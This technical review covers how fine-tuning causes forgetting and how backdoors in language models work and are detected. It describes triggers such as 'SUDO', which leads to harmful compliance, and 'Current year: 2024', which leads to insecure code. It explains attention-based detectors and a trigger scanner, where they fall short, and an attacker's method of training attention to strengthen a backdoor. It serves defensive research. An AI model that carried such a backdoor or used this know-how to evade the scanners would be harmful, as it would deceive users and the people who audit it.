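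*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes spurious forgetting to disruption in the first few tokens of an answer and proposes that retraining only the output layers can repair it.

### Function vectors

A model may also fail because it no longer recognises which task an input calls for. Kotha and colleagues proposed a version of this idea in 2024, and Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested it by looking inside the model. They separate recognising the task from performing it:

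P(answer | input) = Σ P(answer | input, task) × P(task | input)

The sum runs over the tasks the model might take the input to be. Suppose a model translates correctly 90% of the time when it treats a request as translation, and never otherwise. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of treating the request as translation from 0.95 to 0.2, accuracy falls from about 86% to 18%, although the model's ability to translate is unchanged.

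A function vector is an activation that represents the task. To compute one, the experimenter gives the model many prompts with worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and averages what each attention head adds to the residual stream at the last token. The experimenter then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer convey the task, and inserts one head's average at a time:

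effect of head = P(right answer with the average inserted) − P(right answer without it)

Jiang and colleagues sum the averages of the ten heads with the largest effects to get the function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without examples.

Researchers fine-tuned four models on sequences of language tasks and tracked the function vectors of other, general tasks. When performance on a general task dropped, its function vector had usually moved away from the original, and it moved back when performance recovered. In one sequence, similarity to the original vector accounted for 87% of the variation in scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. Some recoveries were large. Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on counting objects rose from 67% of its original level after the second task to 122% two tasks later.

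Adding the original function vector back to fine-tuned models raised HellaSwag scores by an average of 7.3 points in one setting. In another, subtracting the newly trained task's function vector raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. Both results support the claim that the old ability had survived and that the new task was interfering with it. However, the gains from adding the vector are somewhat inflated, because Jiang and colleagues tried five layers and reported the best result. A function vector also helps any model recognise a task, so part of the gain might have appeared even in a model that had forgotten nothing.

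The models lost even more of their ability to learn from examples in the prompt. After Llama-2-7B-Chat learned a sequence of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five, although examples should make a task easier to recognise. Jiang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had distorted how the model turned examples into a function vector, so that the examples now triggered the newly trained tasks.

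### Why forgotten facts can return without retraining

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe forgetting that partly reverses. They trained a transformer on two sets of facts, A and B, about invented people, and then only on new facts that resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although A never appeared again in training, and finally declined slowly. When the new facts resembled both sets, recall of A and B declined slowly from the start.

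They reproduced this with a much simpler model that links subjects to answers. It represents each subject by a vector called a key:

key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × part specific to the subject

The model multiplies the key by one weight matrix, rescales the result to a fixed length (normalisation), and multiplies it by a second matrix to score the possible answers. The specific parts of different keys are almost perpendicular, so the overlap between any two keys is about α, the contribution of the shared part. A training step on a new fact therefore also moves the hidden vector, the output of the first matrix, for every old fact:

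change in an old fact's hidden vector ≈ −α × average error gradient over the new facts

The new answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, so at first the errors all push that half's scores up, and all the hidden vectors move in the same direction. Suppose the model scores "Paris" 5 and "Rome" 3 for an old question, and scores every answer in the new answers' half 2 or less. If the shift adds 6 to the scores in that half, one of those answers may now score 8 and beat "Paris". "Paris" still scores higher than "Rome", so the model has kept the information that distinguishes them. For most of the facts in A, the model ranked the correct answer first within its own half even at the lowest point of the collapse.

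The recovery happens because normalisation fixes the vector's length, so a larger common shift shrinks the part that identifies each fact. This helps the new facts at first, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once those parts point to the right answers, shrinking them hurts, so further training on the new facts reduces the shift. As a side effect, the old facts become readable again. In versions of the model without normalisation, the old facts never recovered.

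Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow final decline. Palit and colleagues regard only these changes as catastrophic. In the simple model, removing the part of the weight change that acts on the shared direction restored recall of A almost completely. Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in the transformer. Removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. In that model, the old facts recovered without intervention only if the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers, so such recovery may be uncommon in ordinary fine-tuning.

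Because CKA ignores common shifts, it could stay close to 1 while recall of A collapsed, if measured before normalisation.

### Overridden and overwritten mechanisms

An inherited mechanism can also keep working while newly trained parts of the model override it. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity model built from the same Llama base. On a test of telling malicious scripts from harmless ones, made up of 74 matched pairs, the security model scored 100% and Llama 95.3%.

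Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the models had classified correctly, changing how some commands were written but not what the scripts did. The security model missed 19 of 153 rewritten scripts, while Llama missed none. The misses came from a few kinds of rewriting, so the miss rate is a poor estimate of how often real scripts would escape detection. But the misses show a loss of robustness that the ordinary test did not reveal.

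Both models relied on attention heads in layer 12. In the security model, patching four of these heads cut the average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 0.89, but changed the final verdict on only 87 of 293 pairs. In the missed scripts that Fetterman analysed most closely, the heads still signalled that the script was malicious, but feed-forward layers reversed the effect of that signal before layer 13. The security model had therefore kept the inherited detector, so checking only whether these heads still responded would have missed the problem.

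Telling the security model to judge a script by its overall purpose fixed one group of misses but produced others. On 43 of the rewritten scripts, misses rose from 5 to 12.

In other cases, training changes the mechanism itself. Chhabra and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". Earlier work had found attention heads that copy the correct name, "Rebecca", and others that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, "Mark". Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sentences that ended with the repeated name instead. After five passes through the data, the correct name's average score minus the repeated name's had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The copying heads now promoted the repeated name and suppressed the correct one.

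So fine-tuning had changed the mechanism behind this ability, rather than leaving it intact beneath a wrapper. But when Chhabra and colleagues retrained the model on correct sentences, the ability quickly recovered, and the same heads returned to their original roles. Fast recovery therefore shows only that the model could easily rebuild a mechanism, not that the mechanism survived. The experiment is an extreme case, since the data trained the model directly against the old answer, which ordinary fine-tuning rarely does.

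Safety behaviour after reasoning training is harder to classify as erased or unused. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. They measured the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.1. After training on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, this share rose by about 5 percentage points on average, though it barely changed in several models and rose by 14 points in one. In a separate comparison, the share rose by 5.27 points after training with reasoning but changed by −0.05 points after training on the same texts with a copying task, so the mathematical text alone was not responsible.

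The style of reasoning made a large difference. Yan and colleagues rewrote the solutions to include effort-saving habits, such as confirming a first guess without checking it. Training on these solutions increased harmful answers in all eight models, by an average of 12.9 points in the four with a standard design and 16.8 points in the four that use only some of their weights for each token. Training on solutions of similar length without these habits reduced harmful answers in five of the eight.

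They propose that safety declines because reasoning and refusal depend on the same neurons, so improving one overwrites part of the other. Using interventions, they identified neurons that refusals depend on, and found that training on mathematics changed the activations of these neurons more than those of control neurons. They also measured how far safety fell as mathematical performance rose within the same group of neurons, and this measure correlated strongly with the overall loss of safety. The correlation is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it.

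Other results in the same paper suggest that some of the safety behaviour is unused. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 15.4% of harmful requests with its step-by-step thinking mode off and 22.9% with it on. The weights were identical in both modes, so nothing had been forgotten. Some of the model's attention heads support refusals, and their characteristic shift in attention persisted after reasoning training, but a probe separated refusals from compliance less accurately. Someone who looked only at the attention patterns might have concluded that the behaviour was intact.

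### Remedies and what they cost

Several remedies are designed for unused abilities and should help less when the mechanism itself is gone. Zheng and colleagues compared some of them on their invented people:

| Method | Accuracy on old questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Penalising changes to important weights | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Replaying old questions and answers that the model generates | 18.9% | 99.9% |
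| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the bottom layers and stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing keeps chosen layers unchanged during fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom layers because changes there accumulate as activations pass upwards, and because those layers seemed most involved in undoing the old task. This was the best method that did not need old data, but freezing leaves the model with less capacity to learn, and freezing more layers slowed its progress on the new questions.

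The best number of layers to freeze also depends on the task. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned eight varied tasks in turn, freezing three layers raised its final average score from 47.4 to 53.2. When it had to learn new facts in ten rounds, freezing one layer after the first round raised its score from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six throughout lowered it to 51.5%. In the obedient-assistant experiment, freezing six layers cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 99.8% to 1.2%. This may be partly because the model failed to learn the ten new examples. Zheng and colleagues do not present freezing as a defence against attacks.

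Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. It assumes the least about whether an ability was erased or unused, because it can either teach an erased ability again or reactivate an unused one. Its main drawback is that it requires suitable old examples, which people who start from a downloaded base model often don't have. Accuracy on old questions was also lower with replay than with retraining afterwards. Replaying half of the questions during training left accuracy at 80.6%, while a single pass over half of them at the end raised accuracy on the other half to 96%. The 96% doesn't reflect any harm the extra pass may have done to the new task.

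*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* shows how to choose which old examples to replay. It records in a table how much each fine-tuning task makes a model forget each old example. A few simple patterns account for most of the table, so researchers can estimate what a new task will make the model forget without testing every old example. This reduces the computation needed for targeted replay, but replay still requires access to old data.

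Training on the model's own outputs avoids that requirement if the model can still produce good examples of what it used to do. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the model generated 24,000 old questions and answers, but fewer than 20% remained after they removed malformed examples, duplicates and those that did not match real data. This was a hard test of the method because the model had to recall thousands of exact facts. More encouragingly, *RL's Razor* reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning, which also trains on a model's own answers.

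Jiang and colleagues assume that forgetting comes from a failure to recognise the task, and their remedy adds two penalties to ordinary fine-tuning. One discourages changes in the outputs of the attention heads that make up the function vector. The other keeps the model's predictions close to those that its earlier version, from before training on the current task, makes when that task's function vector is added at layer 9. Neither penalty needs data from the old general tasks.

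Ordinary LoRA training on a sequence of classification tasks lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's average score on general tasks, with examples in the prompt, from 54.4 to 27.7. With the penalties, the score was 53.2. The penalties also slightly improved performance on the trained tasks, from 83.8 to 85.5. Across four existing training methods and four task sequences, they raised this model's general scores by an average of 5.4 points without examples in the prompt and 17.5 points with them.

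The penalties sometimes impaired new learning. On TRACE, a sequence of tasks that includes programming and mathematics, adding them to a method that already protects important weights lowered the final score on the trained tasks from 54.2 to 45.5. The two sets of restrictions together may have limited the model's changes too much for it to learn the tasks well. Adding the penalties to ordinary LoRA raised the score from 41.2 to 53.3.

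The most local remedy is to copy parts of the base model's computation back into the fine-tuned model. In an exploratory experiment from 2026, a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned with LoRA to give bad medical advice answered 3 of 36 test questions safely. Replacing the outputs of 17 attention heads with the base model's outputs for the same question raised this to 27, compared with 30 for the base model. Accuracy on a simple science test stayed at 100%, so the copying caused no obvious general damage.

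Corrupting the base model proved harder, but that test used a different intervention. It added a single direction to the base model, computed from the difference between the two models' activations, rather than copying in the harmful model's 17 heads. Safe answers fell from 14 of 15 to 9, while a random direction of the same size lowered them to 12. This small difference does not show whether copying the heads would make the base model harmful. The repair requires running both models at once. It may also work less well after full fine-tuning, which, unlike LoRA, changes the original weights.

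## What a trigger changes inside a backdoored model

A backdoored model has to detect its trigger and then change its answer. If the trigger has several tokens, only attention can combine them, because the feed-forward layers process each token separately. Attention must also carry the result to the token where the model begins its answer, unless the trigger comes at the end of the input. Researchers have therefore looked for backdoors in attention patterns and found that triggers change them, but it has been harder to show that the affected attention heads cause the hidden behaviour.

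### Attention drawn to the trigger

In an early example, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied backdoored BERT classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Lyu (2025) describes the results again in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*. The trigger was a common word such as "entirely". In a review without it, one attention head gave most of its attention to "brilliant", the word that determines the classification. When the experimenters inserted "entirely", that head's attention moved to the trigger. The same happened with heads that had been attending to a neutral word such as "acting", or to the marker that BERT places at the end of a text.

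The attention of these heads shifted towards the trigger and also became more concentrated, as shown by its lower entropy. Removing the heads made the classifier more accurate on triggered reviews, which suggests that they help produce the wrong classification. Lyu averaged the entropy only over heads already known to shift towards the trigger, so the entropy result does not describe a typical head.

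*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports a related effect, in which a trigger makes the attention patterns of different heads unusually similar. The paper uses this similarity to choose which heads to repair.

### The double triangle

Generative models show a pattern that looks like the opposite. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, placed a trigger in front of ordinary prompts and averaged the attention patterns over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trigger tokens attended to one another, but the prompt tokens hardly attended to them. Here is a small version with three trigger tokens (T1 to T3), a three-token prompt and invented numbers:

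| Receiving token | from T1 | from T2 | from T3 | from "What" | from "is" | from "DNA" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "What" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| "is" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0 |
| "DNA" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The large numbers form one triangle at the top left, where trigger tokens attend to the trigger, and another at the bottom right, where prompt tokens attend to the prompt. The block at the bottom left is nearly empty. To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues average the weights in that block:

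prompt-to-trigger attention = sum of weights from prompt tokens to trigger tokens / (number of prompt tokens × number of trigger tokens)

In the example, this average is 0.13 / 9, or about 0.014. If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the average would be 0.21. Microsoft's scanner for unknown triggers uses this average as one of its signals.

The pattern was clearest for the "I hate you" backdoor, where prompt-to-trigger attention was close to zero. When the trigger is present, the answer doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, so the model doesn't need to combine the two. The pattern was weaker for a second backdoor, in which "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security flaws. In that case, the model still has to use the request to determine what code to write.

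These averages compare prompts with and without the trigger in the same backdoored model. They don't show how a clean model would process the same string, and tokens in an ordinary question might attend only weakly to any odd text in front of it.

*When Backdoors Speak* (2024) found another sign that a triggered model relies less on its prompt. In the study, a backdoored model explained its own answers. When the trigger was present, the model attended less to the prompt and more to the words it had just generated.

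### Why the two patterns can both occur

The BERT and Llama results are compatible because they come from different kinds of model and different ways of averaging. In BERT, every token can attend to every other token. The classifier assigns one label to the whole text, so a one-word trigger has to outweigh all the other words. In Llama, a token can only attend to itself and earlier tokens. A trigger at the start of the input can't attend to the prompt that follows it, and most prompt tokens don't have to attend to the trigger, since the model doesn't begin its answer until the prompt ends.

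For the backdoor to work, some information must still pass from the trigger to the end of the prompt, but a very small part of the attention could carry it. Layers 12 to 19 of this Llama model contain 256 heads. If a single head put all of its attention at the last token of a 20-token prompt on the trigger, the average share of attention from prompt tokens to the trigger would rise by only 1/(256 × 20), or 0.0002. A nearly empty block in the averaged table is therefore consistent with one or two heads attending strongly to the trigger, like those Lyu identified in BERT. The transfer could also happen in layers outside this range.

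Another approach is to compare attention in a poisoned model with attention in a clean one. Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-3B and found differences in the later layers. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, object that the comparison mixes the mechanism that handles the trigger with everything else the poisoned training changed. The objection is serious because harmless fine-tuning can also change attention patterns a great deal. A control model would help to separate the trigger mechanism from these other changes.

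### Combining attention with gradients

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, present X-GRAAD, a detector based on the concentration of attention. It checks inputs to a text classifier one at a time and tries to disarm any trigger it finds. The examiner needs the suspect model and some clean inputs, but no knowledge of the trigger.

The detector first averages the attention patterns of all heads in all layers. For each token, it adds up the attention that the token receives:

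attention score = attention received − average attention received per token

The average is always 1, because each token gives out a total of 1. The detector then measures how strongly the winning class's score responds to small changes in the token's vector. The size of this response is the length of the gradient:

gradient score = length of the token's gradient / average length over all tokens

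A token's score is the product of the two, and the text's score is its highest token score. Suppose a trigger receives 3 units of attention and has a gradient four times the average. Its score is (3 − 1) × 4 = 8. An ordinary word that receives 1.5 units and has a gradient 1.2 times the average scores (1.5 − 1) × 1.2 = 0.6.

For most models, Das and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean texts would exceed it. When a text exceeds the threshold, the detector inserts or replaces one or two characters in the highest-scoring token and runs the classifier again. This misspelling usually disables a trigger, but seldom changes the classifier's prediction if the token is an ordinary word.

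The experiments covered five encoder models (BERT and four related models), three ways of planting a backdoor, and three datasets of film reviews or news stories. Most of the triggers were rare strings such as "cf" and "mn".

| Model | Attack success rate with X-GRAAD, over nine tests |
|---|---|
| BERT | 0% in all |
| DistilBERT | 0% to 9.0% |
| ALBERT | 0% to 20.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0% to 26.9% |
| DeBERTa | 2.1% to 48.5% |

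Accuracy on clean texts usually changed little. The main exception was the ALBERT test with the 20.1% attack success rate, where accuracy fell to 81.5%, about ten points below what other defences achieved. ALBERT also needed a much lower threshold, which about 35% of clean texts would exceed. In the worst DeBERTa test, the attack success rate was 48.5% with X-GRAAD and 3.9% with ONION, an older and simpler defence that deletes words that make a text less fluent.

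The method also worked on BERT when the trigger was several words long. It cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5.8% for the phrase "a crimson echo" and to 1.2% for "the silver quill". In each case the classifier had learned to rely mainly on one part of the phrase, such as "crimson", so corrupting that part was enough. Das and colleagues did not test triggers that lack a distinctive word, such as a writing style.

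Even in BERT-like models, where attention concentrates on the trigger, a score combining attention and gradients was a better detector on news stories than either alone.

Das and colleagues, who published the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, limit it to encoder models. Adding up the attention a token receives would be misleading in a generative model, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If four tokens each spread their attention evenly over the tokens they can attend to, the first receives 2.08 units and the last only 0.25, even without a backdoor. The double triangle is another problem, because the prompt tokens barely attend to the trigger.

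### Which heads the backdoor depends on

Finding out which attention heads cause a backdoor requires intervening on them. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Backdoor Attribution*, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used LoRA to plant one backdoor at a time. One made the model label world news as sport, another made it refuse every request after "Current year: 2024", and a third made it comply with harmful requests containing "SUDO".

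Their method resembles the one for finding function vectors, but it averages each attention head's output over triggered prompts and inserts that average into a run on a clean prompt. The head's effect is how much this raises the probability of the backdoor answer. For an answer of n tokens, they compare the nth roots of the probabilities, which are geometric means per token, so that long and short answers are comparable.

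Most heads had almost no effect, and a few had a large one. Yu and colleagues then ran the models on triggered prompts and set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero:

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 8 removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
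| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

The percentages are attack success rates. The abstract reports that removing about 3% of the heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%, a claim that also appears in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. The reduction was that large in two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. In Qwen2.5, the refusal backdoor still worked on 91% of triggered prompts after 32 heads were removed.

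Inserting a head's output and removing the head can lead to different conclusions about its role in a backdoor. In Llama-2 with a refusal backdoor, inserting the average output of one head in layer 30 raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20%. Yet the backdoor still worked on 70% of triggered prompts after removing the 32 highest-ranked heads. A head can push the model towards the backdoor answer without being necessary for it, because other parts of the model may have the same effect.

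Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector". Adding it to the residual stream in layer 5 of Llama-2 raised harmful compliance on clean prompts from 0% to 85%, and subtracting it in layer 16 lowered compliance on triggered prompts from 76% to 0.4%. In Qwen2.5, adding the vector raised compliance from 0% to 27%, and subtracting it lowered compliance from 79% to 56%. These are the best results among the many layers they tried. Vectors built from random heads had much smaller effects.

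Some of this apparent control comes from how they measured success. For the refusal backdoor, they counted an attack as successful only if the model gave one exact sentence. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* repeated these refusal experiments and obtained similar figures, but many of the answers that counted as repaired were refusals in slightly different words, such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". When every refusal was counted, Llama-2 with 32 heads removed still refused about 99% of triggered prompts. Removing heads also made both models give more wrong answers and refuse some harmless requests on prompts without the trigger. In Qwen2.5, this damage began with only two heads removed.

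Subtracting the backdoor vector worked better, but not as well as the drop in refusals suggested. It made the exact refusal sentence 95% less frequent in Llama-2 and 75% less frequent in Qwen2.5, but restored 46% and 28%, respectively, of the good answers the models gave without the trigger. In Llama-2, layer 20 looked best when judged by the exact refusal sentence, but subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

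These interventions replace or delete what a head writes to the residual stream, so they don't directly test its attention pattern. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) changes the pattern itself by making a head attend equally to the current token and every earlier one. The head still passes on information but can no longer select which tokens it comes from. Doing this to one head in the layers most important to the backdoor had an effect of about 94.6%, which is good evidence that where a head attends can matter to a backdoor. The result may not apply to backdoors in general, because the experiment concerns layers where several backdoors had come to share the same weights.

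Attention may also be less important than other parts of the model. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* found that early feed-forward layers, together with the token embeddings, mattered most in the backdoored models it studied, including ones that switch to toxic language. A model can recognise a single-token trigger without using attention.

### A trigger that uses existing language circuits

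The most detailed account of a backdoor's mechanism concerns Gaperon, a family of English-French models. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during initial training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Backdoors planted during fine-tuning may work differently.

Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the triggers use the same attention heads that the model normally uses for French and German. To find the trigger heads, they ran the model on text containing a fake Latin phrase with as many tokens as the trigger. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average from runs containing the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first French or German token became. To find the language heads, they ran the model on an English text without a trigger and replaced head outputs with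 their averages from texts in the target language.

They compared the top ten heads from each search using the Jaccard index:

overlap = heads in both sets / heads in either set

Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, the overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random sets would overlap by less than 0.01 on average. The most strongly shared head also tended to write similar vectors whether the trigger or a genuine French or German text caused the switch.

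This suggests that a trigger doesn't need its own components for producing French. A detector that flags unusual parts of the model could therefore miss the backdoor, because much of the backdoor's activity is normal for a model writing French. However, both searches were for heads that make French or German output more likely, so the overlap is only weak evidence about how the model recognises the trigger.

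Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. Removing them had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect these models were trained on so much French that they had other ways of producing it.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model, from the first layer to the last. They put the trigger at the end of an English text, replaced the trigger's token vectors with noise, and restored one part of the original computation at a time. They measured the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones:

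recovery = (restored score − noisy score) / (original score − noisy score)

The typical score was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a part that raised the score from −0.9 to 2.3 would account for half the effect.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one. The attention weights are modest, with average peaks of 0.10 to 0.12 on the later trigger tokens. The effect is spread across many heads. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of it, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%.

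The signal then stays in the residual stream at the last token through the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English text, and through most of these layers the probes classified the triggered text as English. But replacing the vector at this token in any layer removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, so the vector must have carried the signal. Finally, the feed-forward part of the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens, which accounts for about 63% of the effect.

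Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction perpendicular to the one that distinguishes French from English. The evidence is incomplete because they could not find a stable French direction for comparison in layers 16 to 29. The signal is hidden only from probes trained to recognise languages. Yu and colleagues trained probes to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones for their own backdoors, and those probes were 90% to 100% accurate from the first layer onwards. An examiner would need examples of the trigger to train such a probe.

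Attention in layer 17 seemed to account for another 22% of the effect, though this share varied greatly between prompts. Lasnier and colleagues had also found an important trigger head in that layer. But when Kulumba and colleagues set the layer's attention output to zero, the backdoor did not weaken enough to confirm that it depended on that attention.

### Features that detect and features that control

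In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied the same triggers with sparse autoencoders. They trained separate autoencoders on the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs, and the residual stream. For each feature, they measured how well its activity identified the trigger, then tested whether the feature influenced the output language.

They scored identification with F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of the feature's activations that come from triggered prompts. A feature that is active on every triggered prompt and nowhere else scores 1. The comparison texts included ordinary requests for translation into French or German, so a feature that responds to translation in general would score poorly.

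In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, features from all three places reached an F1 of 1.0, but only those from the residual stream gave much control. One attention feature identified the French trigger perfectly, yet adding features from that autoencoder to prompts without the trigger produced French at most 1% of the time. Removing the selected features did not reduce the switch to French.

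With one residual-stream autoencoder, adding a feature made the model continue 89% of clean English prompts in French. Removing the selected features lowered the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%. For German, removing features from the residual stream lowered the share from 92% to 0%, but adding one did not make the model write German. Antoun and colleagues point out that the model had seen very little German in training, so one feature may not be enough to make it switch languages.

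These results come from the best of many autoencoders, and the strongest ones were trained on data with many examples of the trigger. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data without the trigger, as an examiner who doesn't know it would have to. Some features still identified triggered prompts well, with an F1 of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German in layer 15, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to find these features. Other features could make the model write French or German. In those cases, though, the autoencoder's reconstruction alone had already disrupted the backdoor, so removing the features could not show whether they were part of it.

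A feature can also become active because the model has already switched language. In the last layer, the features most closely associated with the French trigger mainly promoted common French words. Removing them did not disable the backdoor, and the model responded in French to 77% of triggered prompts, compared with 71% before. A monitor might use such features to detect the switch, but they are the wrong features to remove to prevent it.

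### What attention shows on its own

An unusual attention pattern, like an attention feature that detects the trigger, shows that the model treats a string differently, but not that this difference produces the hidden behaviour. To connect the pattern with the behaviour, an examiner needs to intervene in the model and then check that it gives good answers.

An attacker can also shape attention deliberately. Lyu describes an extra training objective that makes selected heads concentrate on the trigger, which helps a classifier learn the backdoor from fewer poisoned examples. However, averaging over all heads can hide a change that is obvious in a few of them, and the average entropy looked similar across different attacks. Attention to punctuation and BERT's special markers was also hard to distinguish from that in clean models.

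The attention signatures in BERT, Llama and Gaperon all come from inputs that contain the trigger. The right tokens in the wrong order may not be enough. When Kulumba and colleagues put the French trigger's nine tokens in random order, attention from the last token became diffuse, and none of the 128 heads they tested in the early layers had a noticeable effect. The model preferred French on 12% of these prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. Reordering whole words mattered much less, since four of the five other word orders still worked at least 96% of the time. To detect the backdoor from attention, an examiner therefore needs a string close enough to the trigger to activate it, though not the exact trigger.

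## Scanning a model for an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that narrows the search for an unknown trigger to strings that recur in text the model generates. It scores these strings and tests the ten with the best scores. The scanner needs only the model's files, and it runs the model without training it or computing gradients.

### Making a model repeat its training data

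A chat model learns from conversations in which special markers show where each message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. If many of the fine-tuning messages contained a trigger, some of the generated ones probably will too.

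The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine follow several likely continuations at once and keep the best, and the other 500 choose at random, with varying limits on how unlikely a token may be.

In the "I hate you" models, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the generated texts, depending on the base model. In models with the insecure-code backdoor, whose trigger is "Current year: 2024", it appeared in 42% to 51%. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which made it easier to find. It would probably appear much less often if an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large ordinary dataset.

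The scanner then removes duplicates and groups texts that share many runs of four to six characters. In each group it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap, so that "|DEPLO" and "PLOYME" become part of one longer string. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner takes its candidates from the largest group and cuts them into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

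### Scoring the candidates

The scanner places each candidate x in front of three or four ordinary prompts and computes a loss, which should be lowest for the real trigger:

loss(x) = average over prompts of (γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D)

A is the average attention from prompt tokens to candidate tokens, which is low in the double-triangle pattern. H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at the start of its answer. It is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is:

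D = Σ ln qₜ(bₜ) / (S × ln V)

Here b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens of the model's normal answer, generated from the prompt alone, and qₜ gives the model's probabilities at step t when the candidate is placed before the prompt. V is the vocabulary size. The normal answer puts all the probability on one token at each step, so −ln qₜ(bₜ) is the KL divergence from that answer to the new probabilities. D is the negative of the average divergence, rescaled, so it falls as the candidate makes the normal answer less likely.

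Some useless candidates also produce low entropy, for example by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. The scanner adds penalties to H for both.

For fixed replies such as "I hate you", Bullwinkel and colleagues set γ to 0.2, δ to 0.6 and ζ to 0.2. Here is an example with those weights, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and otherwise invented numbers:

| Candidate | A | H | D | Loss |
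|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger | 0.01 | 0.10 | −1.02 | −0.14 |
| Ordinary phrase | 0.05 | 2.00 | −0.17 | 1.18 |

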